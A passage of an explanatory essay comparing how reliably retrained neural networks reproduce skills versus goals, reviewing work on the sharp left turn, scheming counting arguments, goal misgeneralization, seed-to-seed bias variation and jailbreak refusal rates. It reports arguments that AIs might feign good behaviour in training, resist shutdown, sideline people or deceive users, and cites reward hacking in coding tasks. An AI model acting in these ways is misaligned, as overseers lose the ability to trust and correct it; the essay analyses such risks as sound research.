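| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 50.9 | 25.5 | 74.1 |
| BiT | ImageNet | 6.4 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 25.3 | 12.7 | 48.0 |

Disagreement and error each rose three- to fourfold on ObjectNet for both models. Part of the rise in disagreement comes from the choice of objects, since the runs also disagreed more often on ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object (24.5 per cent for ResNet-50 and 9.4 for BiT). Even so, the disagreement would have given a developer with no labels for the new photographs good reason to distrust the models. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed it, because the ResNets' scores on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, even though two runs typically gave different answers to half the photographs.

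Agreement is much less informative than disagreement. Two ResNets gave the same answer to 49.1 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs, but each was right on only about 25.9 per cent, so at least 47 per cent of their shared answers must have been wrong. On McCoy's passive sentences, no copy got more than 4 per cent right. There were only two possible answers, so any two copies must have given the same wrong answer to at least 92 per cent of these sentences.

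Testing on a few correctly labelled sentences would have revealed this mistake, but training more copies would not have. A model that gets 4 per cent of such sentences right has about a 1 in 600 chance of answering two randomly chosen ones correctly.

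## Why might values recur less reliably than capabilities?

McCoy's test sentences have correct answers that any English speaker can supply. An AI's values are harder to check, because a system can answer a test question correctly for many different reasons. Some writers therefore expect values to vary more between runs than capabilities do. Others think any capable system that learns from human writing will arrive at much the same idea of what is good.

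### Does the world correct goals?

Soares (2022) argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalise further than alignment (trying to do what people want). He expects some AI eventually to become competent far outside its training conditions, in fields such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this the sharp left turn, and expects the AI to stop behaving well when it happens.

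Soares argues that good thinking has a structure of its own, so many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately, just as many different problems about bags of apples teach the same arithmetic. A system that adds wrongly will do worse whatever its goal, so it faces constant pressure to add correctly. Soares compares this to a well that systems slide into. But a system with the wrong goal can still reason accurately, and no comparable force pulls its goal towards the one its makers intended.

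Evolution is Soares's main example. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and so gave them hunger and a sex drive. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Soares observes that clever people are often eager to correct their beliefs, but not to replace the enjoyment of food with a calculation of how much they must eat to reproduce.

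He also expects that as a system becomes more capable, the good behaviour instilled by training will be undermined. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown would conflict with the system's own reasoning.

If this argument applies to repeated training, separate runs should acquire similar skills but may not acquire similar goals. They could still share a goal if the training data pushed every run toward it. Evolution can't show whether goals recur, because human intelligence has evolved only once.

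Pope challenges the comparison with evolution in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, arguing that human abilities took off for reasons specific to evolution. He says arguments like Soares's assume that gradient descent will build some inner process that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent could add them.

A commenter on Soares's post raised a different doubt, that even if accurate thinking and the single-minded pursuit of goals share a deep structure, an AI could become a superb scientist long before it pursued goals coherently. Matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, but when people learned to harness huge amounts of energy in the industrial revolution, they did not soon learn to make huge amounts of matter.

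Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, compares the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment with the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Optimists argue that an AI with a robust motivation to be helpful can apply it in a wide variety of new situations. Pessimists question whether the motivation was robust to begin with. Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI, and is mostly pessimistic.

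Soares expects models to do better on alignment tests as they become more capable, so he treats good results as only weak evidence of alignment. He admits that this will leave sceptics unconvinced until it is too late. It also means his claim rests mainly on one historical case and a theory of why that case should repeat.

### Counting the goals that fit

*Scheming AIs*, a report by Joe Carlsmith, gives a well-known version of another argument for expecting bad goals, one that doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. A schemer here is an AI that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some hidden aim. It can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now will help it achieve that goal later, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that score well, so, other things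 being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies to the counting argument with a parody. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. One chosen at random would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. By the logic of the counting argument, trained networks should do no better, but in practice they learn to add.

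According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The principle works for a die only because somebody made it fair, and only if you count its faces. If you count the ways a die could be oriented in space, the principle implies that it should often come to rest on a corner. Counting functions therefore can't show what training will produce without a measure, a rule for how much probability each function gets.

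Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right things to count. Counting goals makes most sense if an AI stores its goal in one place and has separate machinery that can pursue whatever goal is stored there. They think training is unlikely to produce this design, because maintaining machinery for goals the system never has takes a lot of resources. On their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and we summarise those habits when we say it has a goal.

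Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but it would catch just as many if it were aiming at small black dots, so Fodor argued that natural selection could not have given it one aim rather than the other. They reply that there is no precise aim to discover, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

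That deals with the puzzle about meaning but not with the practical worry, because the two descriptions imply different responses when someone throws the frog a black pellet. If frogs from separate lines of evolution treated pellets differently, their aims would differ in the sense that matters for recurrence. Belrose and Pope list how such patterns behave in unfamiliar situations as a major open question. Given that uncertainty, they are very confident in putting the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

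### Counting with a measure

Byrnes answered the parody in a comment on the essay by supplying a measure. Describe each possible AI as a long string of bits. If the first *K* bits settle everything that matters about it, the remaining bits can be anything, so the share of all strings that describe this AI is:

2^(−K)

Counting strings therefore favours short descriptions, and the same preference also explains why networks learn to add. The parody fails against this version of the argument because this version counts strings rather than functions.

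Byrnes then points out that "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". A design that leaves its goal open will take its goal from whatever random bits come next. If it takes 20 bits to name helpfulness, only about one in a million of the strings that begin with "the goal is" will name it. All the others would still pass training if the AI is capable enough to scheme. Byrnes says the argument is negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out that kind of scheming.

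Counting possibilities is less clearly useful when they have different weights. Another comment gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but anyone can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. A defender of the counting argument replied that under every reasonable measure he could define, most of the weight still falls on goals that differ from human values.

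*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes the middle position that counting possible goals is a reason to be uncertain, but not a reason to be confident of disaster. It illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle) is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until you know how the chord is chosen, and the post argues that the same is true of goals.

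A commenter objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals. The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all possible DNA strands that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, since most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up training that produces "don't kill us" as easily.

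These versions of the argument have opposite implications for recurrence. If each run fills an open goal slot at random, two runs will almost never share a goal. If training instead favours the simplest goal that fits the data, runs will tend to agree, though possibly on a goal nobody intended.

### A simple stand-in for human values

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues, 2025) uses singular learning theory to develop the second possibility. It argues that even if the training data fully determined what the AI should do, training could still produce different behavior. This could happen, for example, if developers had written a constitution and thousands of pages of guidance that only one way of behaving fits perfectly. Most worries about goals start instead from data that don't determine what the AI should do.

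The trade-off is the one between loss and the local learning coefficient (LLC). Suppose that a simple stand-in for the intended values has an average loss that is higher by *d* and an LLC that is lower by *g*. Leaving out smaller terms, the Bayesian posterior prefers the stand-in for as long as the number of examples *n* satisfies:

n / log n < g / d

With *g* = 100, the stand-in is favored until there are about 1.4 million examples if *d* is 0.001, and about 17 million if *d* is 0.0001. A stand-in that goes wrong only in rare cases adds very little loss, so it takes a great deal of data to replace it.

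Human values may be especially open to this kind of substitution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe these values as involving many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions, so a rough version could be much simpler and still give the right answer on most of the training data. They add that companies often compress finished models to run on phones or robots, which trades accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

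The same bias applies to capabilities. McCoy's copies of BERT all learned a crude rule about passive sentences, which had nothing to do with values. The argument distinguishes values from capabilities only if simplifying a value reduces complexity more, or is penalized less in training, than simplifying a skill. This seems plausible for fine moral distinctions, but nobody has measured it.

Pepin Lehalleur's group cites an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) as evidence that gradient descent makes this kind of trade-off. In the experiment, transformers trained on a regression task first approached a solution with a low estimated LLC, then moved to one with lower loss and a higher LLC, as the theory predicts. But the simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised the training tasks. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't show that simplicity leads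 to bad behaviour.

The paper's second reason to worry is that some unwanted patterns may be well established in the data. For example, acquiring resources helps with nearly any goal, so a network could learn to pursue them from many kinds of training. It might also learn that people make comparatively poor decisions, and then sideline them without openly contradicting them. Such patterns would probably recur because they are so widespread.

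The group does say that structures related to alignment "might be" more fragile than those related to capability when conditions change, though it adds that researchers know little about how the two compare. Researchers have found that a little further training can undo a model's safety training, which suggests that the safety training made only shallow changes. But if the main argument is right, retraining the model with a new seed would not reveal the problem, because most runs below the critical amount of data would learn the same stand-in.

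### Is goodness there to be found?

The opposing view is that human values are not especially complex once a system understands the world well. This view draws on the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed mainly by John Wentworth, which holds that the world can be summarized compactly in certain ways and that many kinds of mind will find those summaries.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas, which you can work out from any reasonably large part of the gas. Once you know the temperature and a few other quantities, such as pressure, measuring the molecules in one corner tells you almost nothing more about the molecules in another. Anyone who wants to predict how the gas will behave without tracking every molecule therefore has good reason to use temperature. If "good" is a concept of this kind, capable systems should converge on it as they do on temperature.

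In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a researcher known as Davidad defends this view against another researcher, Gabriel. Davidad believes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models went from merely mirroring human values to understanding what it means to be good. He accepts that a system can in principle have strategic ability without moral ability, as a brilliant chess program does. But he thinks that in practice the most efficient way to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent, and that models acquire goodness along with the rest.

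Gabriel thinks no human or machine has found such an abstraction yet. He says that if moral questions were like integrals, people would agree on a definition of the subject and would have solved whole classes of problems. Instead, people still argue about abortion, punishment and how to raise children, and language models give contradictory answers depending on how a question is worded. Davidad replies that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral.

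They also disagree about what counts as evidence. Davidad's confidence returned after long conversations with language models, and he thinks people with over a thousand hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours. He does not think question-and-answer tests can capture what he means at all. Gabriel objects that spending so much time with a model changes people and makes them worse judges of it.

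Davidad concedes that models still often try to deceive their users, and blames this partly on training that rewards cheating in programming tasks. If he is right, the models' behaviour varies with the situation even though their concept of goodness is sound. A commenter noted that a model may know what is good and not care. Another reader doubted that human writing contains a single concept of goodness. He reported that earlier versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, gave more moralistic answers about drug use when asked in Russian.

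The dialogue contains no comparison of training runs. Davidad's one testable prediction is that much of the confusion over classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. Gabriel's complaint about contradictory answers suggests an earlier test. If models have found a natural abstraction, their answers to hard moral questions should become more consistent across wordings, languages and training runs as the models grow more capable.

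### Convergence among similar learners

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a weaker explanation of why systems form the same concepts. It proposes that different learners converge on the same concept when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings, and may stop converging when either changes. Sharks and dolphins, for example, have similar bodies despite their very different ancestry, because both need to swim fast and water resists them in the same way. But both also inherited a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same sea without one, have a completely different shape.

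Storing and processing information always takes resources, so nearly all learners face pressure to represent the world compactly. An exact physical description of an apple would need around 10^25 numbers, but treating it as a single object reduces this to a handful, such as its position and momentum. Almost any mind that deals with apples should therefore come to treat them as objects. Other pressures depend on the learner. For example, an animal that relies on smell will form different concepts from one that relies on sight.

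Agreement between image classifiers and people can depend on such details. Ordinary classifiers label normal pictures as people do, but not adversarial examples. The post describes work by Fort and a colleague, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. Changes that fool these classifiers usually make sense to people too. For example, a change that turns a cloud into a mountain adds a dark outline and uses the white of the cloud as snow. Human-like concepts of clouds and mountains emerged from ordinary pictures, but only in networks with a suitable design.

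The post applies this distinction to goodness. Claude Opus 3 has led some people to believe that training can find a general, perhaps natural, concept of good. If the concept is natural, it should hold up when a powerful system relies on it. If it is only convergent, the model and its users may agree in a very large number of cases but disagree once something optimises hard for the model's version. The post leaves open which is true.

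Several readers found the distinction between natural and convergent concepts unclear. One argued that the relevant pressures, to predict well and use little time and memory, are nearly universal anyway. That reader guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction in general, though it might be one for a system whose task is to predict people. Another pointed out that human moral instincts evolved in primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members, so human cultures might converge on an idea of good that intelligent insects living in colonies would not share.

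Retraining with a new seed cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses, because both predict that runs with the same data, design and training pressures will agree. Comparing models from different companies is only a slightly better test, since most of them learn from much the same human writing.

### An illustration with one skill and one goal

A made-up example shows how a skill could recur while a goal varies, even though training treats both alike. Suppose that a network has two adjustable numbers. The first, *a*, is its error in some skill. The second, *b*, measures how far its goal is from the intended one. Every training example tests the skill, but only a share *p* of the examples would reward one goal over another. The loss is:

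L = a² + p·b²

Now suppose that training with *n* examples leaves the two numbers distributed in proportion to exp(−nL), as in a Bayesian posterior with a flat prior. Each then follows a bell curve around zero, and the standard deviations across runs are:

spread of a = 1/√(2n)

spread of b = 1/√(2np)

With 10,000 examples, the spreads are as follows:

| Share of examples that separate the goals | Spread in skill | Spread in goal |
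|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.22 |
| None | 0.007 | No limit |

When one example in a thousand separates the goals, the goal varies about 32 times as much across runs as the skill does. Making the goal vary as little as the skill does now would take a thousand times as much data if *p* stayed the same. When no example separates the goals, the loss is flat in the direction of *b*, so neither training nor the geometry of the loss gives any information about the goal.

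Plain gradient descent gives a similar result. In the example, each number shrinks at a rate proportional to its share of the data. When *p* is 0.1 per cent, by the time the skill error has fallen to a millionth of its starting value, the goal has moved only about 1.4 per cent of the way towards the intended one, so each run would keep nearly the goal it started with.

Real networks differ from this example. A bias towards simple solutions could pull every run towards the same value of *b* even when *p* is zero, so the runs would share a goal that the data never tested. The example also treats skill and goal as separate numbers. Davidad would presumably reject that, since he thinks the concepts a system needs for its skills also shape its idea of what is good. If *b* depends on *a*, examples that test only the skill will also constrain the goal.

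Even Murfet, one of the main advocates of studying this geometry, describes the problem in similar terms. He says that the data does not fully encode what developers intend, or that developers cannot be sure it does. Many models may have the same low loss and high safety scores, and it is difficult to determine which of them carries out the intention. Ranking them by LLC gives a reason to expect one model over another, but not to expect the intended one.

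### What training pins down

In the illustration, *b* is a value only in name. It could equally stand for a skill that the data rarely test, and it would vary just as much. This suggests another reading of the dispute, in which the important distinction is between what training determines and what it leaves open, regardless of whether it is a capability or a value.

Evidence from both sides of the supposed divide between capabilities and values supports this. McCoy's copies of BERT varied widely in their ability to tell the subject of a sentence from its object, because few of their training examples required it. A small amount of data that distinguishes between goals can also change which one an AI learns. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an AI trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right instead of seeking the coin.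 Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Belrose and Pope's view of goals also fits this reading, because if goals only summarise behaviour, they should vary as other behaviour does.

A narrower version of Soares's argument still holds. Reasoning well helps with almost every task, so nearly all the training data test it, and so does use after training ends. Few training examples distinguish an AI that wants to help from one that wants to seem helpful, and after training there may be none. Values would then vary more than capabilities in practice, even if nothing about values is inherently special. The remedy would be to find or create examples that distinguish the two goals, and to keep doing so while the system is in use.

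The views make different predictions about what researchers should find when they train the same kind of model repeatedly:

| View | If only the seed changes | If the data or design change |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are a free parameter (Soares) | Skills agree, but goals need not | Skills still agree, but goals need not |
| Random bits fill in the goal (Byrnes's version of counting) | Goals nearly always differ | Goals nearly always differ |
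| Training favours a simple stand-in (Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues) | With too little data, most runs share the same wrong goal | More data can replace the stand-in with the intended goal |
| Goodness is a natural abstraction (Davidad) | Capable models share a concept of good | They still share it |
| Goodness is a convergent abstraction | Models share a concept of good | The concept may come apart |
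| Only what the data test is pinned down | Goals agree as well as skills that the data test equally often | Agreement rises and falls with the share of data that test the goal |

The last prediction would be the easiest to check. Researchers could train many networks on data that tests a skill and a goal equally often, then compare how much each varies across the networks on new inputs. The skill and the goal would also need to be equally hard to learn. If the goal still varied more, the difference would have to come from something about values other than the amount of relevant data. If the two varied equally, Soares could answer that none of these networks has yet taken the sharp left turn.

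## Do networks trained the same way acquire the same goals and dispositions?

Goals are easiest to tell apart from skills in game-playing agents, because observers can judge how well an agent moves separately from where it goes. Researchers usually train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out moves and training makes the moves that led to reward more likely.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such agents to study goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the goal its designers rewarded. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the system no longer does anything sensible. They think goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous, because an incapable system can only cause accidents, while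 a capable one can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes.

### A coin at the end of the level

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which agents rewarded only for reaching a coin learned to go right instead. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, the coin had always been at that end, next to a wall. The agent could therefore have learned to head for the wall, but further tests suggested that it had learned to go right.

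An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the group worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. The trained agents missed the visible coin less often than that, so the coin had some influence on them, even though it was always at the end of the level during training.

The group also gives a mathematical definition, which compares two explanations of the path *τ* that an agent takes. On one explanation, the agent is pursuing some goal *R*. On the other, it is a mere "device" *d*, which follows a fixed rule without any goal. Each explanation gets a score:

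goal score(τ) = Σ P(R) · P(τ | R)

device score(τ) = Σ P(d) · P(τ | d)

The sums run over all possible goals and rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward but the goal score is, on average, higher than the device score. Suppose there are three equally likely goals, and the agent runs straight to the end of the level. If this path has a probability of 0.6 under the goal of moving right and almost none under the other two, the goal score is about 0.2. If only one fixed rule in a hundred would produce the path, the device score is 0.01. A goal then explains the path much better than a fixed rule, and the most likely goal is moving right. The result depends on the probabilities P(R) and P(d) that someone chose beforehand, and counting goals had the same problem.

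Other games gave similar results. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In a third game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

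In each experiment the behaviour was consistent across several seeds, so these runs shared a wrong goal, much as McCoy's copies of BERT shared a mistake about passive sentences. Langosco's group expects agents to learn whatever stand-in tracks the reward during training and is easier to learn than the reward itself, and the same stand-ins are available in every run. The experiments used too few seeds to show whether the behaviour would stay consistent over hundreds of runs.

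### A thousand agents in a small maze

In another of Langosco's experiments, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line in a maze. In testing, the agent had to choose between a red line, which matched the reward's shape, and a yellow gem, which matched its colour. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this on a far larger scale. They first noticed that the original test was flawed because the program shrank the picture of the maze before the agent received it, which made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze of five squares by five, with pure colours and no dead ends. Training an agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours,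 so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

They measured skill as the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference separately, as how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted 80 per cent as a full preference.

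The first 100 agents differed only in their seeds, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. Many preferred a green line to the yellow gem, while others preferred the gem. Agents with opposite preferences were equally good at finding their way. If the researchers had tested only the red line, they would have concluded that nearly all the runs had learned similar preferences.

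Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced most of this to how computers store colour. The agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and training does not favour one over the other. An agent that relies on the red grid sees a yellow gem clearly but not a green line. They checked this by training 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and offering them a red line and a green line, and the agents split about evenly between the two. How strongly agents favoured green accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in their choices between a yellow gem and a red line.

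This explanation also weakens the claim that the agents had different goals. On a black background, an agent that responds only to red cannot detect a green line. The skill measure would not show this, because reaching either object ended the game. Such an agent could not have competently pursued the green line, so its choice is no evidence about its values.

The agents that relied on green are a better example. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so an agent that reliably picks the line must be responding to something else, perhaps its shape. The choice of grid alone does not explain why one agent preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem. Skill and preference were not completely independent, since agents that preferred the red line to the green one lost some of their skill in that test, while those that preferred the green line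 did not.

The researchers then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another of the 512 did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure colour.

One case in 512 gives only a rough estimate of the true frequency, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also searched 22 measurements for each agent with several tools for finding anomalies, and a search that broad will usually find something unique. But if a disposition does appear in one run out of 512, a study of 100 runs would miss it 82 per cent of the time, and a study of three runs would almost always miss it.

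Of the studies of goals and dispositions, Ramanauskas and Şimşek's comes closest to a fair comparison of skill and preference, because it measured both on the same agents in the same levels. Its weakness is that the agents had little to learn. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the maze may be too uniform for an agent to learn anything that generalises meaningfully, and they expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape.

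### Gender bias in retrained language models

Researchers infer a language model's dispositions from its answers. In an early example, *The MultiBERTs* (2021) presents 25 versions of BERT pretrained from different seeds and tests for gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. If a sentence mentions a doctor and then "she", a biased model may wrongly treat "she" as referring to someone else. The score is the correlation between a model's tendency to link professions with men or women and the actual share of women in each profession.

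Before scoring each version, the researchers trained it further to work out what pronouns refer to, and they did this five times for every pretraining seed. The average score for a seed was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If pretraining had made no difference, the standard deviation would have been about 0.05. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the later training accounts for only about a fifth of the variance and pretraining for the rest. Two of the versions still differed by 0.20 after 25 further rounds of training each. D'Amour's group had found similar variation on a different task.

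Two pretraining runs can also have similar overall bias but differ on particular professions. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports a correlation of only about 0.60 between runs' scores for individual professions, so one run's scores would account for about 36 per cent of the variation in another's.

These results established that retraining can change a disposition, but not that dispositions change more than skills do, because a spread of 0.11 in a correlation has no obvious equivalent in percentage points of accuracy. The models are also small and date from before post-training became standard.

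### Knowledge and bias across fine-tuning seeds

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) directly compared models trained the same way with different seeds. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a choice depends on whether the description of a treatment gives its survival rate or its death rate.

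Each bias score compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent difference and a negative score means the opposite of the expected bias. For knowledge, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Here are some of the results for the three seeds:

| Model and instructions | Score | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
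|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Preference for the status quo | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Framing effect | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | MMLU | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| T5, Flan | Overvaluing what one owns | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| T5, Flan | MMLU | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These examples are among the more variable biases. Averaged over all 32 biases, the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.08 and 0.13, depending on the model and the instructions, while that of the overall MMLU score was at most about 0.01. By this measure, biases look roughly ten times as variable as knowledge.

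But the overall MMLU score is an average over many subjects, so ups and downs in separate subjects cancel out. Itzhak and colleagues therefore compared the 32 biases with 17 individual subject categories, and found that the biases varied only slightly more. Even that difference may be an artefact, because the bias scale is twice as long as the MMLU scale. Halving the bias scores to match could eliminate or reverse it.

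Not all 32 biases are dispositions in the relevant sense, either. Favouring one's own group or disliking losses is close to a preference, but hindsight bias is more like a reasoning error, so a model could show it through lack of skill.

Averaging over seeds revealed some stability. The average scores of the three runs correlated with those of the versions that the models' original developers had fine-tuned, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak's group also tested whether the models' overall patterns of scores grouped by pretrained model or by instructions. They used the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are tight and well separated. It was 0.104 when they grouped the patterns by pretrained model, 0.028 by instructions and 0.014 at random.

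They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The grouping is statistically significant but loose, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data. Nobody pretrained either model twice for this study, so it cannot show whether a second pretraining run on the same data would produce the same biases.

### Teaching a model political opinions

A value that training covers directly may vary less. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on American survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They varied the share of training examples with the first group's answer from 0 to 100 per cent.

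If a model gives the first group's answer to *n₁* questions and the second group's answer to *n₂*, its agreement score is:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means the model sides equally with both groups. The models tended to exaggerate imbalances in the training data. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B was trained to imitate example answers, it scored 0.26 on data that were 40 per cent Democratic and 0.72 on data that were 60 per cent Democratic.

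Liu and colleagues repeated the training on party questions with two more seeds. The standard deviation of the agreement score, combined over all the mixtures, was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and training method. For all three models, it was lowest when training ended with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two given answers. Changing the data from 40 to 60 per cent Democratic moved the score by 0.46, so the data mattered much more than the seed.

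We would expect this if training determines whatever behavior the data test. Every training example concerned the opinions that the researchers later measured, and the seed comparison used reworded versions of questions covered in training. Runs might agree less on new political questions. All the runs also started from the same pretrained models. The seed comparison covers only opinion scores, so it cannot show whether skills varied more or less than opinions did. The researchers found that performance on general tasks didn't change systematically with the mixture of opinions, but that finding compares mixtures rather than seeds.

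An overall score can hide disagreement over particular questions, as with the professions. Two models that each agree with Democrats on 60 per cent of the questions could still give different answers to as many as 80 per cent of them.

Models with the same score can also differ in how easily their answers change. The researchers added to the prompt a statement attributing the other party's answer to some source. Llama models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage of training switched 2 per cent of their answers, while those that were neutral at first and later came to lean Democratic switched 9 per cent.

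Another of their experiments complicates the idea of counting how many examples test a value, because it shows that data can influence a value without appearing to have anything to do with it. They had opinionated teacher models answer ordinary questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller student models on the answers. The students moved slightly towards their teachers' political or religious leanings, although the data contained no questions about opinions. Pairs of teachers with opposite leanings differed by about 63 percentage points on average, and their students by between 1.5 and 5.6 points on the questions that the teachers' training had covered.

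### Which requests a model refuses

To find out what pretraining contributes, researchers have to repeat it, which takes a lot of compute. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used models that another project had already pretrained, with three different seeds for each of 25 training datasets. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, producing 150 models of 1 billion parameters each.

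They gave each model 3,212 harmful requests worded to make refusal less likely, collected 20 responses to each request, and recorded how often the model refused. They then compared two models by the correlation between their refusal rates across the requests. The correlation is high if both models refuse the same requests often and the same requests rarely.

With only 20 responses per request, luck would keep even two identical models from a perfect correlation. The researchers estimated each model's reliability by comparing its odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones. If *r* is the raw correlation and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two reliabilities, the corrected correlation is:

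r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

In one comparison, for example, this raised the correlation between models from the same pretraining run from 0.932 to 0.985. The averages for the 150 models, after correction, were as follows:

| What two models share | Correlation of refusal rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 data collections. The gap between the first two rows also appeared in models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, and in a test with different safety data.

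The correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because some requests are difficult for every model to refuse, so any two models will agree to some extent. On a subset of 1,212 prompts, the researchers could estimate how much of each refusal rate came from the underlying request and how much from the general style of wording. With both removed, the gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that shared only the data rose from 0.210 to 0.525. What remains seems to be largely specific to each run. A model's refusal rates were enough to identify, every time, which of the 75 pretraining runs it came from.

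The pretraining data accounted for 49 per cent of the variation between models in average refusal rate, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the order of the safety training for 19 per cent. These shares are imprecise (the first could be anywhere from 12 to 70 per cent), but the data clearly affect the overall rate more than they affect which requests a model refuses. Someone who ranked two data collections by refusal rate, using one model from each, would still get the ranking wrong about 23 per cent of the time.

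The group used another AI model to label the responses, and it often mislabelled refusals as compliance. The average compliance rate was 53 per cent by its labels, and 28 per cent after the researchers corrected for its errors. They also labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. By those labels, models from the same pretraining run were again more alike, with an uncorrected correlation 0.156 higher (uncertainty range 0.036 to 0.294).

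### Repeating the same seed

Chang's group also repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed to test whether such reruns diverge, as Kwok's experiments suggested they might. The group checked that the starting weights were identical and that the examples came in the same order.

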